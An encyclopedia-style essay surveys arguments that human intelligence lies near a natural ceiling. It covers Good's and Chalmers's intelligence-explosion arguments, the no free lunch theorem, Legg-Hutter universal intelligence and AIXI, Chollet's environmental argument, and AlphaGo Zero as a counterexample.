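# Arguments that human intelligence is near a natural ceiling for general intelligence

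## What the ceiling claim says and which argument it is meant to block

Some writers hold that human intelligence lies near a natural ceiling, meaning that no mind, evolved or built, could be far more capable than a human one. The capability they mean is general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across a wide range of tasks and environments, including unfamiliar ones. Pocket calculators and chess programs are therefore not counterexamples. Some writers appeal to the limited data available to any learner, others to the unpredictability of the world, and François Chollet, the creator of the Keras machine-learning library, argued in a 2017 essay that a mind's environment sets the limit. Most of these writers are arguing against the view that machines of human intelligence would soon lead to machines of vastly greater intelligence.

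### The argument from better designers

That view goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than any person can. Those machines would design even better ones, and the process would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

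The argument assumes that a machine can be much more intelligent than a person. If that is impossible, the first such machine is never built and the process cannot repeat.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote the argument so that a critic would have to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is artificial intelligence beyond the most intelligent human. AI++, which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

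1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise also carries the proviso "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to go no further. A ceiling is not a defeater in this sense, because under a ceiling there is nothing further that people could be stopped from building.

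Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine and that engineers will eventually simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Someone who believes in the ceiling can accept this, since a limit at the human level still allows machines to be as intelligent as humans.

For the second premise he relies on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction doesn't qualify, because it produces human-level intelligence but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar weakness, because improving an emulation only makes it a closer copy of the brain. Computer programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution look more promising, since engineers can usually improve them. If AI comes from an extendible method,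 or from emulation that then helps people find one, AI+ should follow.

The third premise is Good's argument in a stricter form. The first AI+ system is AI₁, its creator is AI₀, and δ is the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s. If each system can build a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself, enough generations will produce AI++. With δ at 1.1, a gain of 10% each time, the 49th generation is the first to be more than 100 times as intelligent as AI₀. The key assumption, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also assumes that intelligence can be compared across very different systems.

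### Where the ceiling enters

Chalmers writes that an opponent of the extension premise might hold that humans lie at a "limit point in intelligence space". Intelligence space is the range of possible minds, and a limit point in it would be a ceiling on ability, meaning a level of cognitive ability that no possible system can much exceed. Suction pumps have a similar ceiling. At sea level they cannot lift water more than about ten metres, however strong the motor, because the atmosphere pushes the water up and the pump only removes the air above it. In several of the arguments about minds, the limit likewise comes from the surroundings. But a pump at the bottom of the well pushes the water from below and can raise it far higher, so a limit on one kind of device need not apply to every device that does the same job.

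The opponent could also say that humans occupy a local maximum, a design that no small change improves, although better designs exist further away. A candle maker can adjust the wax and the wick until any further adjustment makes the light worse, but no series of adjustments will turn the candle into a brighter electric lamp. If human minds are like the candle, far more capable minds are possible, but nobody reaches them by making small changes to minds like ours.

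Chalmers doubts that a local maximum would stop designers. Minds can differ along an enormous number of dimensions, so a design that can't be improved in one direction may well be improvable in another. Designers can also see a promising region some distance away and go straight to it, which he calls hill-leaping. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar point about biology in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Animals never evolved steel bones or wheels because no series of small useful steps leads there, yet engineers build skyscrapers and cars. A local maximum is therefore a much weaker obstacle than a ceiling, since one new route is enough to get around it.

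What a ceiling blocks depends on where it lies. A ceiling at the human level blocks the second premise, because no method of making minds would be extendible. A somewhat higher ceiling allows AI+ but blocks the third premise. The computer scientist Drew McDermott took roughly this second position in a commentary on Chalmers's paper. He allowed that there might be AI+ but saw little reason to believe in AI++, and objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply*, which answers 26 commentaries, that the second premise needs only a small, finite extension. He added that the third premise does not need a single method to work forever, because more intelligent systems would find new methods.

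McDermott thought it would be surprising if the least intelligence that can sustain a civilisation were also the greatest intelligence possible. So a sceptic and a proponent agree that there is some room above human intelligence, but differ over how much. Chalmers defines AI++ as intelligence at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. A ceiling could rule out AI++ and still permit machines that outthink every person alive, so a writer who calls superintelligence impossible may be denying only that AI++ is possible.

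### Failure of takeoff and diminishing returns

Chalmers treats limits in intelligence space as one of three structural obstacles to an intelligence explosion, and the other two are easy to mistake for it. One of these is failure of takeoff, in which more intelligent systems are possible but humans are not intelligent enough to build one, just as chimpanzees are not intelligent enough to build a computer. Chalmers replies that people already seem able to simulate physical systems and improve on what they simulate, and that there is no obvious reason for the brain to be an exception.

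Diminishing returns worry him more. Here people do make a more intelligent system, and that system makes another, but the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. If the halving went on forever, intelligence would level off about 21% above its starting point. This would look like a ceiling to an observer, even though more intelligent systems would still be possible and a designer with a different approach might build them.

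Whether the gains shrink depends on the proportionality thesis, and the evidence for it is thin. Chalmers argues that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person was small on the scale of all possible minds, yet it allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. This is suggestive, but a single comparison between two people is weak evidence about what would happen over fifty generations of machines. Chalmers also reports a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a superteacher is a teacher who surpasses all existing teachers. Because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone will believe this. Chalmers observes that a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and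 that the brain's capacity may force the gains to shrink. A defender of Good's argument has to explain why designing minds is different. One difference is that a designer, unlike a teacher, can change the system's capacity, but this helps only if greater capacity is possible.

Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he thinks the prospects for an intelligence explosion may depend largely on it. Yudkowsky wrote a long paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, on how fast a system's cognitive gains grow when it uses them to make further gains, and presented the question as an open problem.

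### A limit on what ability achieves

The ceiling claim is about how able a mind can be, which is different from how much ability helps with a particular task. In some tasks, ability beyond a certain level adds little success. In noughts and crosses that level is very low, because two players who make no mistakes always draw, and a child can learn to make none in an afternoon. A genius or a machine can do no better than draw against that child, but this doesn't show how intelligent the genius or the machine is.

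Either ceiling can exist without the other. Minds might have no practical upper limit on ability and still gain nothing at noughts and crosses. Or a task might have a lot of headroom, meaning a wide gap between the best human performance and the best possible one, while a ceiling on ability kept every mind from using it. The forum post *The Power of Intelligence* treats the two questions separately. It assumes a superintelligence with arbitrarily high cognitive ability and any amount of memory and computing power within the laws of physics, and it treats the claim that such a system would have practically unbounded power as a further assumption.

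Good's argument depends on returns to intelligence in only one task, the design of intelligent systems. If extra ability stops helping there, the result is what Chalmers calls diminishing returns. A ceiling on how much intelligence helps in some other task, such as a board game or even a profession, does not affect the argument. Ceilings in many other tasks would, however, limit what a superintelligence could do in the world.

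### Which superintelligence a ceiling would exclude

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, a speed superintelligence does what a human can do but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, and it need not be faster.

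A ceiling on ability rules out quality superintelligence but still allows a human-level mind that runs a thousand times faster, at least if one follows Chalmers in stipulating that greater speed alone is not greater intelligence.

It is less clear whether the ceiling claim covers collective superintelligence. The EA Forum entry on the subject, which follows Bostrom, defines it by the system's overall performance across many very general domains. If the ceiling applies to every possible system, and a large organisation counts as one, then it applies to organisations, which already do things that no single person could. The claim is far more plausible if it is only about the quality of individual minds, but then it could be true without keeping machines at a human level of achievement. Yudkowsky argues in his reply to Chollet that if a computing system pursues its goals coherently as seen from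 outside, describing it as one agent or a hundred makes little difference to the consequences. Chalmers likewise thinks that speed and numbers alone might produce something close to AI++, even if human minds were near the limit in every other respect.

### How high the limit is

Hardly anyone in this dispute believes in unlimited intelligence. Chalmers says that relativity and quantum mechanics, or even a finite supply of energy, would keep an intelligence explosion from going on indefinitely. Yudkowsky grants that the smartest possible mind could not expand faster than light, and that it would stop growing when it ran out of atoms and negentropy, roughly the usable order that any physical process consumes. The ceiling claim goes further by placing the limit near human intelligence, so an argument for it has to show that the limit is that close.

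Yudkowsky (2017), in *Harmless supernova fallacy*, named a class of arguments that ignore how high a limit is. One variety, "bounded, therefore harmless", is the argument that a supernova cannot be infinitely energetic, because that would violate the laws of physics, and so a flame-retardant jumpsuit will be enough protection. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a finite amount of energy can still be far more than a jumpsuit can withstand. Similarly, a proof that intelligence has a maximum would not show whether that maximum is slightly above the best human or a million times further off.

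Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist, raised an objection to Chalmers that has a similar gap. He argued that an ordinary computing machine can never create a machine of a higher computational class, one that can compute things no ordinary computer can, and so that AI could never lead to AI++. Chalmers answered that if human minds are computational at all, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the same class. The boundary of the class may be real, but Bringsjord gave no reason to think that any human is close to it.

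The fallacy lies in arguing from the mere existence of a limit, so someone who offers independent grounds for a low limit does not commit it. Exposing the fallacy also does not show that the limit is high. Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible. He relies on the size of the space of possible computations, and on how surprising it would be if evolution had come close to exhausting it. The size of the space alone is weak evidence. There are a vast number of possible bicycles, but it does not follow that one of them is ten times as fast as those on sale.

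Yudkowsky tests any argument that superhuman general intelligence is impossible by asking why it does not also show that humans could never far surpass chimpanzees. Chimpanzees too have bodies, depend on an environment and obey the laws of physics, so an argument that uses only such facts fails the test. A defender of the ceiling can pass it by naming a limit that humans are close to and chimpanzees are not. For instance, if people with science and writing already extract nearly everything that the available evidence can teach, a more able mind would have little left to learn from it. A chimpanzee's failure to learn the same things would not count against this argument.

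## Whether general intelligence exists and can have a maximum

The claim that human intelligence is near a ceiling assumes that minds can be ranked on a scale of general intelligence. Chalmers makes the same assumption. Chollet rejected it in his 2017 essay, writing that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". If he is right, machines cannot have more of it than humans. He appealed to a mathematical theorem for support.

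### The no free lunch theorem

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the no free lunch theorem for search problems, in which an algorithm looks for the best value of an unknown function. They proved that all search algorithms do equally well on average if every possible function counts equally. The same holds for prediction.

Suppose a function gives a yes or no answer for each of three inputs, A, B and C. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions. A predictor sees the answers for A and B and has to guess the answer for C. If both answers were yes, the function could be yes-yes-yes or yes-yes-no. Whether the predictor expects another yes or a change, it is right for one of these functions and wrong for the other. The same is true for the other three pairs of answers, so every predictor is right for four of the eight functions, and tossing a coin does just as well on average.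 More data doesn't help, because even with 99 known answers out of a hundred, two functions are still possible, and they disagree about the last input.

Chollet took this to mean that a problem-solving algorithm can only be good at particular problems. In the passages that MIRI's reply quotes, he adds that every intelligent system we know is highly specialised, an octopus in being an octopus and a human in being human. On this view, it makes no sense to call one mind more intelligent than another without saying which problems it solves better.

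Critics accept the theorem but object to applying it to a world in which some functions are far more likely than others. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it trivial and wrote that citing it to show anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky explains the objection with coin flips. Someone who counts all sequences of flips as equally likely must still give even odds after a thousand heads in a row, because a thousand heads and then a tail is exactly as likely as a thousand and one heads. Real environments are more regular. An electron has the same charge each time anyone measures it, on the Moon as well as on Earth. Yudkowsky grants that people would be helpless in a universe without such regularities, so human intelligence is not general in an absolute sense. But people have walked on the Moon and octopuses have not, which he takes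 as a sign that humans can solve a much broader class of problems.

The theorem is also a poor defense of a ceiling. If every function counts equally, 50% is both the best and the worst possible average, so humans are at the ceiling, but so are worms and coin tosses. Claiming that humans have come close to a limit and chimpanzees have not requires a measure on which the two differ.

### A ladder of predictors

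Yudkowsky argues that generality comes in degrees, and compares four ways of predicting a sequence of heads and tails.

The simplest method is to always assign heads a probability of 0.73. No method can do better for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but the guess is poor for most other coins and never improves.

Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every frequency of heads as equally likely at the start, is more general. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). That is 1/2 before the first flip and 5/6 after four heads and no tails. If the 73% coin lands heads 146 times in 200 flips, the rule gives 147/202, or about 0.728, which is close to the fixed guess of 0.73. If another coin lands heads only 14 times in 200, the rule gives about 0.074, while the fixed guess is still 0.73.

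Laplace's rule predicts coin flips from the number of heads and tails so far, without using their order. If the sequence runs HTTHTTHTT, the rule's estimated probability of heads settles at about 1/3 for every flip. A person soon notices the pattern and predicts each flip with near certainty. People are therefore more general predictors than Laplace's rule.

The top method, Solomonoff induction, considers every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far. Each extra bit in a program halves its starting weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth. This method can learn any sequence that a short program generates. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states that, for a deterministic sequence of this kind, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints it. But no computer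 can fully carry out the method, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to find out which will ever produce the sequence.

Yudkowsky calls the ordering informal, but it is a good answer to Chollet. Each predictor does well in more of the likely real-world environments than the one ranked below it, and loses little accuracy by being more general. On a fair coin, for example, Laplace's rule soon gives odds close to even. The ordering is weaker as evidence against a ceiling. The only predictor ranked above humans cannot be built, so the comparison does not show how much better than a person a real machine could be.

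### A measure with a maximum

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter put a number on generality in 2007. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measured it as follows:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

- π is the agent's policy, a rule that settles what it does after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- ν is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
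- V(π, ν) is the total reward that the policy can expect in that environment. Later rewards usually count for less, and the scale runs from 0 to 1.
- K(ν) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine.
- Σ means that one adds up the results for all computable environments.
- Υ, the agent's universal intelligence, lies between 0 and 1.

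The factor 2^(−K(ν)) gives simple environments more weight. Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with a complexity of 2 bits and a complex one with 5. Their weights would be 1/4 and 1/32. A specialist that earned full reward in the complex environment and none in the simple one would score about 0.03. An agent that earned half the possible reward in each would score about 0.14. If both environments had equal weight, as in the no free lunch theorem, the two agents would tie.

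Hutter had already described the agent with the highest score, which he named AIXI. It considers all computable environments with the same weights as in the formula, drops those that conflict with its experience, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across the rest. Υ is that same weighted reward, so AIXI has the highest score by definition, and intelligence on this measure has a maximum. No computer can reach it, because none can compute AIXI's choices exactly. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter describes AIXI as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm.

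AIXI's score is a limit on average success across all computable worlds, but AIXI is not the best agent in every world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent that starts with knowledge of the Earth can do better here than AIXI, which starts with none. For example, Google's self-driving system would drive a car better than AIXI, though it would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

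### Whether a maximum prevents an intelligence explosion

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) considers what the maximum means for Chalmers's argument. At face value, it makes an intelligence explosion impossible. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, perfect play would be the limit of intelligence, however fast computers became. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game, but the search is too long to carry out, so chess programs can keep getting closer to the limit without reaching it. Hutter suspects that the real world, which is vastly richer than chess, is more like chess than noughts and crosses, since machines can approach AIXI but no machine can be AIXI.

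The room left near the limit depends partly on the scale. If I is a score between 0 and 1, the formula 1/(1 − I) turns scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000, and moves the maximum to infinity. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, because a program at 0.5 seems only slightly worse than one at 0.501, wherever the limit is. But he grants that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny difference in score might determine which survives or holds power. He compares this to a race decided by a split second, though he admits that the analogy is weak.

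Chalmers notes a similar problem with his own argument. If it succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts it to measures that agree reasonably well with intuition. The claim that humans are near the ceiling needs the same restriction, because a score of 0.99 is close to the maximum on a scale that ends at 1, but infinitely far from it if the scale is stretched so that 1 becomes infinity.

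Hutter doubts that people are already near-optimal at achieving their goals, but he cannot rule it out. In favour of the idea, he observes that behaviour that once looked irrational often turns out to be rational when one identifies the right goal. Against it, he points out that dogs are more intelligent than worms and humans more intelligent than dogs, and he knows of no good argument that humans should be close to the top. He concludes that much more intelligent machines are plausible, but that it is unclear whether the result would count as an intelligence explosion. If humans are near the maximum, later minds could differ from ours only in speed and available information. People could then record what those minds did and follow it in slow motion.

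Improvement may also stop well short of the maximum, as it would under diminishing returns. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) raises the further possibility that different intelligence explosions would end at different levels.

### The choice of reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine, which works roughly like a programming language. An environment that takes a few lines to describe in one language may take many pages in another. This hardly matters for Solomonoff induction, because changing the machine adds at most a constant number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter proved that agents such as AIXI have no comparable guarantee.

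Leike and Hutter start their proof from any computable policy, even a foolish one such as always pressing the left of two buttons. They then construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but never rewards it again once it does anything else, an outcome they call hell. They show that one can choose the weights so that AIXI considers this environment about 99% likely. AIXI then expects less than 1% of the possible reward from pressing the right button, so it keeps pressing the left one as long as it expects more than 1% from doing so. Because it never tries the right button, it never finds out that nothing bad would have happened. Solomonoff induction avoids this trap because the next item in a sequence appears whatever the predictor guessed.

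As a result, an AIXI with one set of weights can score close to the minimum on a version of the measure that uses another set, and any computable policy can score close to the maximum on some version. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective. If human behaviour is computable, humans score close to the maximum on some version, but an agent that always presses the left button also does so on some version.

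One can fairly object that nobody would choose a reference machine with hell built into it, but ruling out such machines requires a criterion for a natural one, and Leike and Hutter report that attempts to find one have not succeeded. Until somebody does, the formula can show that a maximum exists but not how close humans are to it.

### The case against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence almost as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But there are a great many possible goals and environments, and they think any set of weights for combining them is arbitrary. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible model might give it a very different score.

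They also don't think that human intelligence can serve as the standard. People regarded chess as a pinnacle of intellect until machines mastered it. The standard also favours what our species does well. Humans learn languages easily, but they can't sense electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be what they call strange intelligence, far better than people in some areas, worse in others, and prone to mistakes that few people would make. For example, image classifiers that recognise objects under a huge range of conditions can fail when someone alters a picture in ways people can't see. Critics have taken such failures as proof that the programs lack real intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

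Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the usual picture of progress to climbing a mountain, and reply that there is "no well-defined summit or three-quarters mark". If they are right, it makes no sense to say that humans are near the summit or that machines are on their way to it. But some comparisons are still possible. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible metric. And a system that is better than another at every task ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This comes close to being better at every task, so one could recognise a superintelligence without a single scale.

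Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that machines with uneven abilities are much more likely, and that people will probably stay ahead in some areas as long as machines' architecture differs from that of brains. This is a forecast about which machines people will build, and it doesn't imply an upper limit on any particular ability.

### "General" and "universal" intelligence

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a public argument in December 2025 over whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that it does not. He said that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that, by the no free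 lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialise to some degree. He called a system general if its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thought that brains come close to this.

LeCun's main example was chess, which people play badly because they can't hold enough lines of play in memory. Hassabis found it more remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all. The two positions are compatible, since people may be able to learn an enormous range of things and still do many of them badly.

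LeCun's position doesn't support a ceiling, because machines are far ahead in his own example. He is also a co-author of *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), in which Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues propose replacing the idea of artificial general intelligence with the goal of a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They consider Hassabis's definition of general intelligence either impossible to measure or inconsistent, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*.

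If a brain can learn anything computable, as Hassabis holds, then no other computable mind can learn something that a brain in principle cannot. This would show only that the two can learn the same things given unlimited time, memory and data, not that human intelligence is near a ceiling. With enough pencils and paper, a patient clerk could beat the world chess champion by working through a chess program by hand. The clerk might not know that the symbols stood for chess moves, and would be no better at chess afterwards.

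### What is left of the ceiling without a scale

If Chollet is right that general intelligence does not exist, this weakens the case for a ceiling more than the case against one. Without a common scale, there are no levels of general intelligence and so no highest one. A critic can still object that Good's talk of ever more intelligent machines is too vague, but can't also claim that humans are near the top. Chollet still allowed for some comparisons, and in 2019 he proposed defining intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills.

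A defender might say instead that humans are at the ceiling because no system could beat them at one thing without being worse at another. Economists call this condition Pareto optimality. It is far too easy to meet. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, even one that always takes the same action, is Pareto optimal across the class of all computable environments.

Even without a general scale of intelligence, it makes sense to claim that particular abilities have ceilings, for example that nobody could be much better than the best humans at proving theorems or writing programs. One can look for evidence about each ability separately, and the claim may well be true of some and false of others.

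Chalmers restates the argument for an intelligence explosion in the same terms. He replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is a capacity that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming ability, and H is a capacity that people care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning. The argument needs two premises:

1. Humans can create systems with more G than they have themselves, and in those systems and their successors any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
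2. Any level of H can be reached if G is high enough.

It follows that, absent defeaters, G will rise far above the human level and H will rise with it, though the second premise allows H to rise more slowly. If each generation has 10% more G than the one before, and a hundredfold increase in H takes a thousandfold increase in G, then H will increase a hundredfold within 73 generations. The link between G and H can also be indirect. Better programmers may be no happier than worse ones, but they might be better at designing happy systems, and Chalmers thinks this would be enough for happiness to increase as well.

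Chalmers regards it as an open question how strongly different capacities are correlated. Abilities that rise together in people may not rise together in machines, and the uneven profiles that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe are a reason to expect that they won't. A machine might become a vastly better programmer but remain a mediocre negotiator. Its progress would then affect the world less than Good expected, even if neither ability had a ceiling.

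A ceiling blocks the restated argument only if it applies to G. If programming ability is the self-amplifying capacity, a limit on chess or conversation is irrelevant, and the sceptic needs a reason why nothing could program much better than the best human programmers. The no free lunch theorem does not provide one. It implies that the best and worst programmers perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, yet in practice some programmers are much better than others.

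## The argument that intelligence depends on its environment

Chollet's 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, also contains an argument that doesn't need the no free lunch theorem. It starts from situated intelligence, the view that intelligence belongs to a brain, body, culture and environment together, and not to the brain alone. In the passages that MIRI's reply quotes, the argument runs roughly as follows:

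1. Every mind is specialised for a particular body and setting.
2. A mind becomes intelligent only by growing up in a culture.
3. Most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in tools, institutions and shared knowledge.
4. The environment, and not the brain, is now the bottleneck on human intelligence.
5. A better brain in the same environment would therefore gain little.

Chollet compares improving only the brain to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory. Output stays the same if the machines along the belt can't keep up. His conclusion follows from the claim that the bottleneck is outside the brain, and he uses the rest of the argument to make that claim plausible.

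The idea is older than the essay. In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen argued that intelligence has to be extended, embedded and embodied. By this he meant that a mind needs aids outside the brain, surroundings to act in and a body to act with.

Chollet's argument depends largely on his definition of intelligence as "the meeting of great problem solving capabilities with a great problem", which he gives in the AI Podcast Clips interview *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*. By this definition, someone who never meets such a problem has only potential intelligence. He thinks many people today may be as gifted as Einstein without anyone knowing, because they never found the right problem at the right time.

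On this definition, anything that limits what a brain can achieve also limits its intelligence. But a racing car in a traffic jam moves no faster than a van, even though its engine is more powerful. Chollet describes a level of ability beyond which more ability yields little extra success. He makes this a limit on intelligence by counting the surroundings as part of intelligence. Good's argument was about ability itself, so the definition alone doesn't answer it. Chollet still has to show that a better brain would achieve little more than a human one.

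### A human brain in an octopus

To show how specialised minds are, Chollet imagines a newly made human brain in an octopus's body on the sea floor. He doubts that it would learn to use eight limbs or survive for more than a few days. He argues that human brains have built-in expectations about the body, such as hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head. A baby needs these to start controlling its body.

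Nobody has put a human brain in an octopus's body, and Yudkowsky calls the outcome an empirical question. He compares two ways a brain could expect a human body. It could be like a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 and never learns. Or it could be like Laplace's rule started with imaginary counts of 72 heads and 26 tails, which also begins at 0.73 but changes with each flip. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, the rule's estimate falls to 0.13 after a thousand flips and to less than 0.08 after ten thousand. A brain of this second kind would be clumsy in an octopus's body for a while and then improve.

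Adults do learn to control things that are nothing like a human body, such as the cars and aeroplanes Yudkowsky mentions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, writes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, though he cites no study. He also observes that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so a mind can do without some of the senses its species normally has. However, these people all grew up in human bodies, and a pilot steers with human hands, so their success doesn't show what a newborn brain would do with eight arms.

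The question matters less for machines, because a designer isn't stuck with the expectations evolution gave human babies. Yudkowsky points out that people could use Keras, Chollet's own software, to train a program to move the arms, and he considers this the closest comparison to an AI that improves itself.

Even if Chollet is right about the octopus, his example concerns a brain badly matched to its body, so it doesn't show how intelligent a brain could be in a body that suits it.

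Chollet concludes from such examples that intelligence can expand only if mind, body and environment develop together. Yudkowsky accepts that even a very general learner needs some experience of a new problem, but the amount needed may be small. An AI's dependence on an octopus body would hardly matter if it could learn to use that body in three days, but would matter a great deal if learning took thirty years. The octopus example doesn't help to decide between these possibilities.

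### Growing up without a culture

Chollet writes that children who grow up in the wild from their earliest years become "effectively animals" and can no longer learn language when they return to society. He admits there is little evidence. The existing evidence is also hard to interpret, because a child in the wild lacks care and company as well as education, and nobody knows how the same child would have developed at home.

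Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that human children may need other people to develop normally. He compares this to the part of the brain that handles vision, which doesn't develop well without light because it evolved where light was always present and could come to depend on it. If one child in ten had grown up in total darkness throughout human evolution, he thinks, brains would very likely have evolved to prepare for sight without light. Children have likewise always grown up among other people, so there was no selection for brains that could develop without them. Feral children may therefore show that human brains need other people, without showing that every possible mind does.

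An AI can also have a culture. If Chollet is right that intelligence requires one, that is a reason to give machines a culture, and companies already do this by training language models on far more human writing than any child encounters. Dwarkesh estimates that a person has heard and read about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood, and that leading AI models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. It is harder to say whether reading about a culture is a good enough substitute for taking part in it.

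### Knowledge outside the brain

Chollet has a stronger case when he says that people owe most of their abilities to civilisation. An engineer who designs a bridge relies on mathematics that took centuries to develop and on steel that other people know how to make. Chollet infers that no individual could design an artificial mind. He accepts that civilisation as a whole may do it, but argues that each AI, like each person, would then be unable to build an AI greater than itself.

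Yudkowsky objects that this inference requires the very general assumption that once civilisation has worked hard on a problem, no single agent can get much further alone. He offers the board game Go as a counterexample. People have studied Go for thousands of years, and even the most talented player learns from earlier games and stronger opponents. Yudkowsky thinks nobody who had to work out the game alone could beat a professional.

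*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, starting with the rules and no human games. For any position, its neural network gave each possible move a probability and estimated who would win. Before each move, the program searched ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations, which took about 0.4 seconds and usually led to a better move than the network's first choice. After each batch of games, training adjusted the network to match the search results and the actual winners more closely. The improved network then made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

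AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played 4.9 million games in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network played 29 million games against itself over 40 days, then won 89 out of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that human experts use and came to prefer some that nobody had known.

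Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did. Accumulated human knowledge also helped it play better at first, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned without that knowledge, was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

This disproves the general assumption, though much of what Chollet says about civilisation is unaffected. AlphaGo Zero did without human knowledge of Go, but its designers relied on decades of computer science and on specialised chips. The program also needed a great deal of experience. It played 4.9 million games, which would take a person playing ten a day more than 1,300 years. It could get this experience quickly because a computer can play Go against itself many times a second.

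Yudkowsky's other counterexample is a chess game that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played against the public in 1999. According to Microsoft's *Kasparov Makes First Move* (1999), visitors to a website had 24 hours to vote on each move, with advice from four chess players aged 14 to 19. Microsoft reported that more than 50,000 people voted. Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky infers that one slightly better brain can beat thousands of others, because people share their thoughts slowly and don't combine into a larger mind very efficiently.

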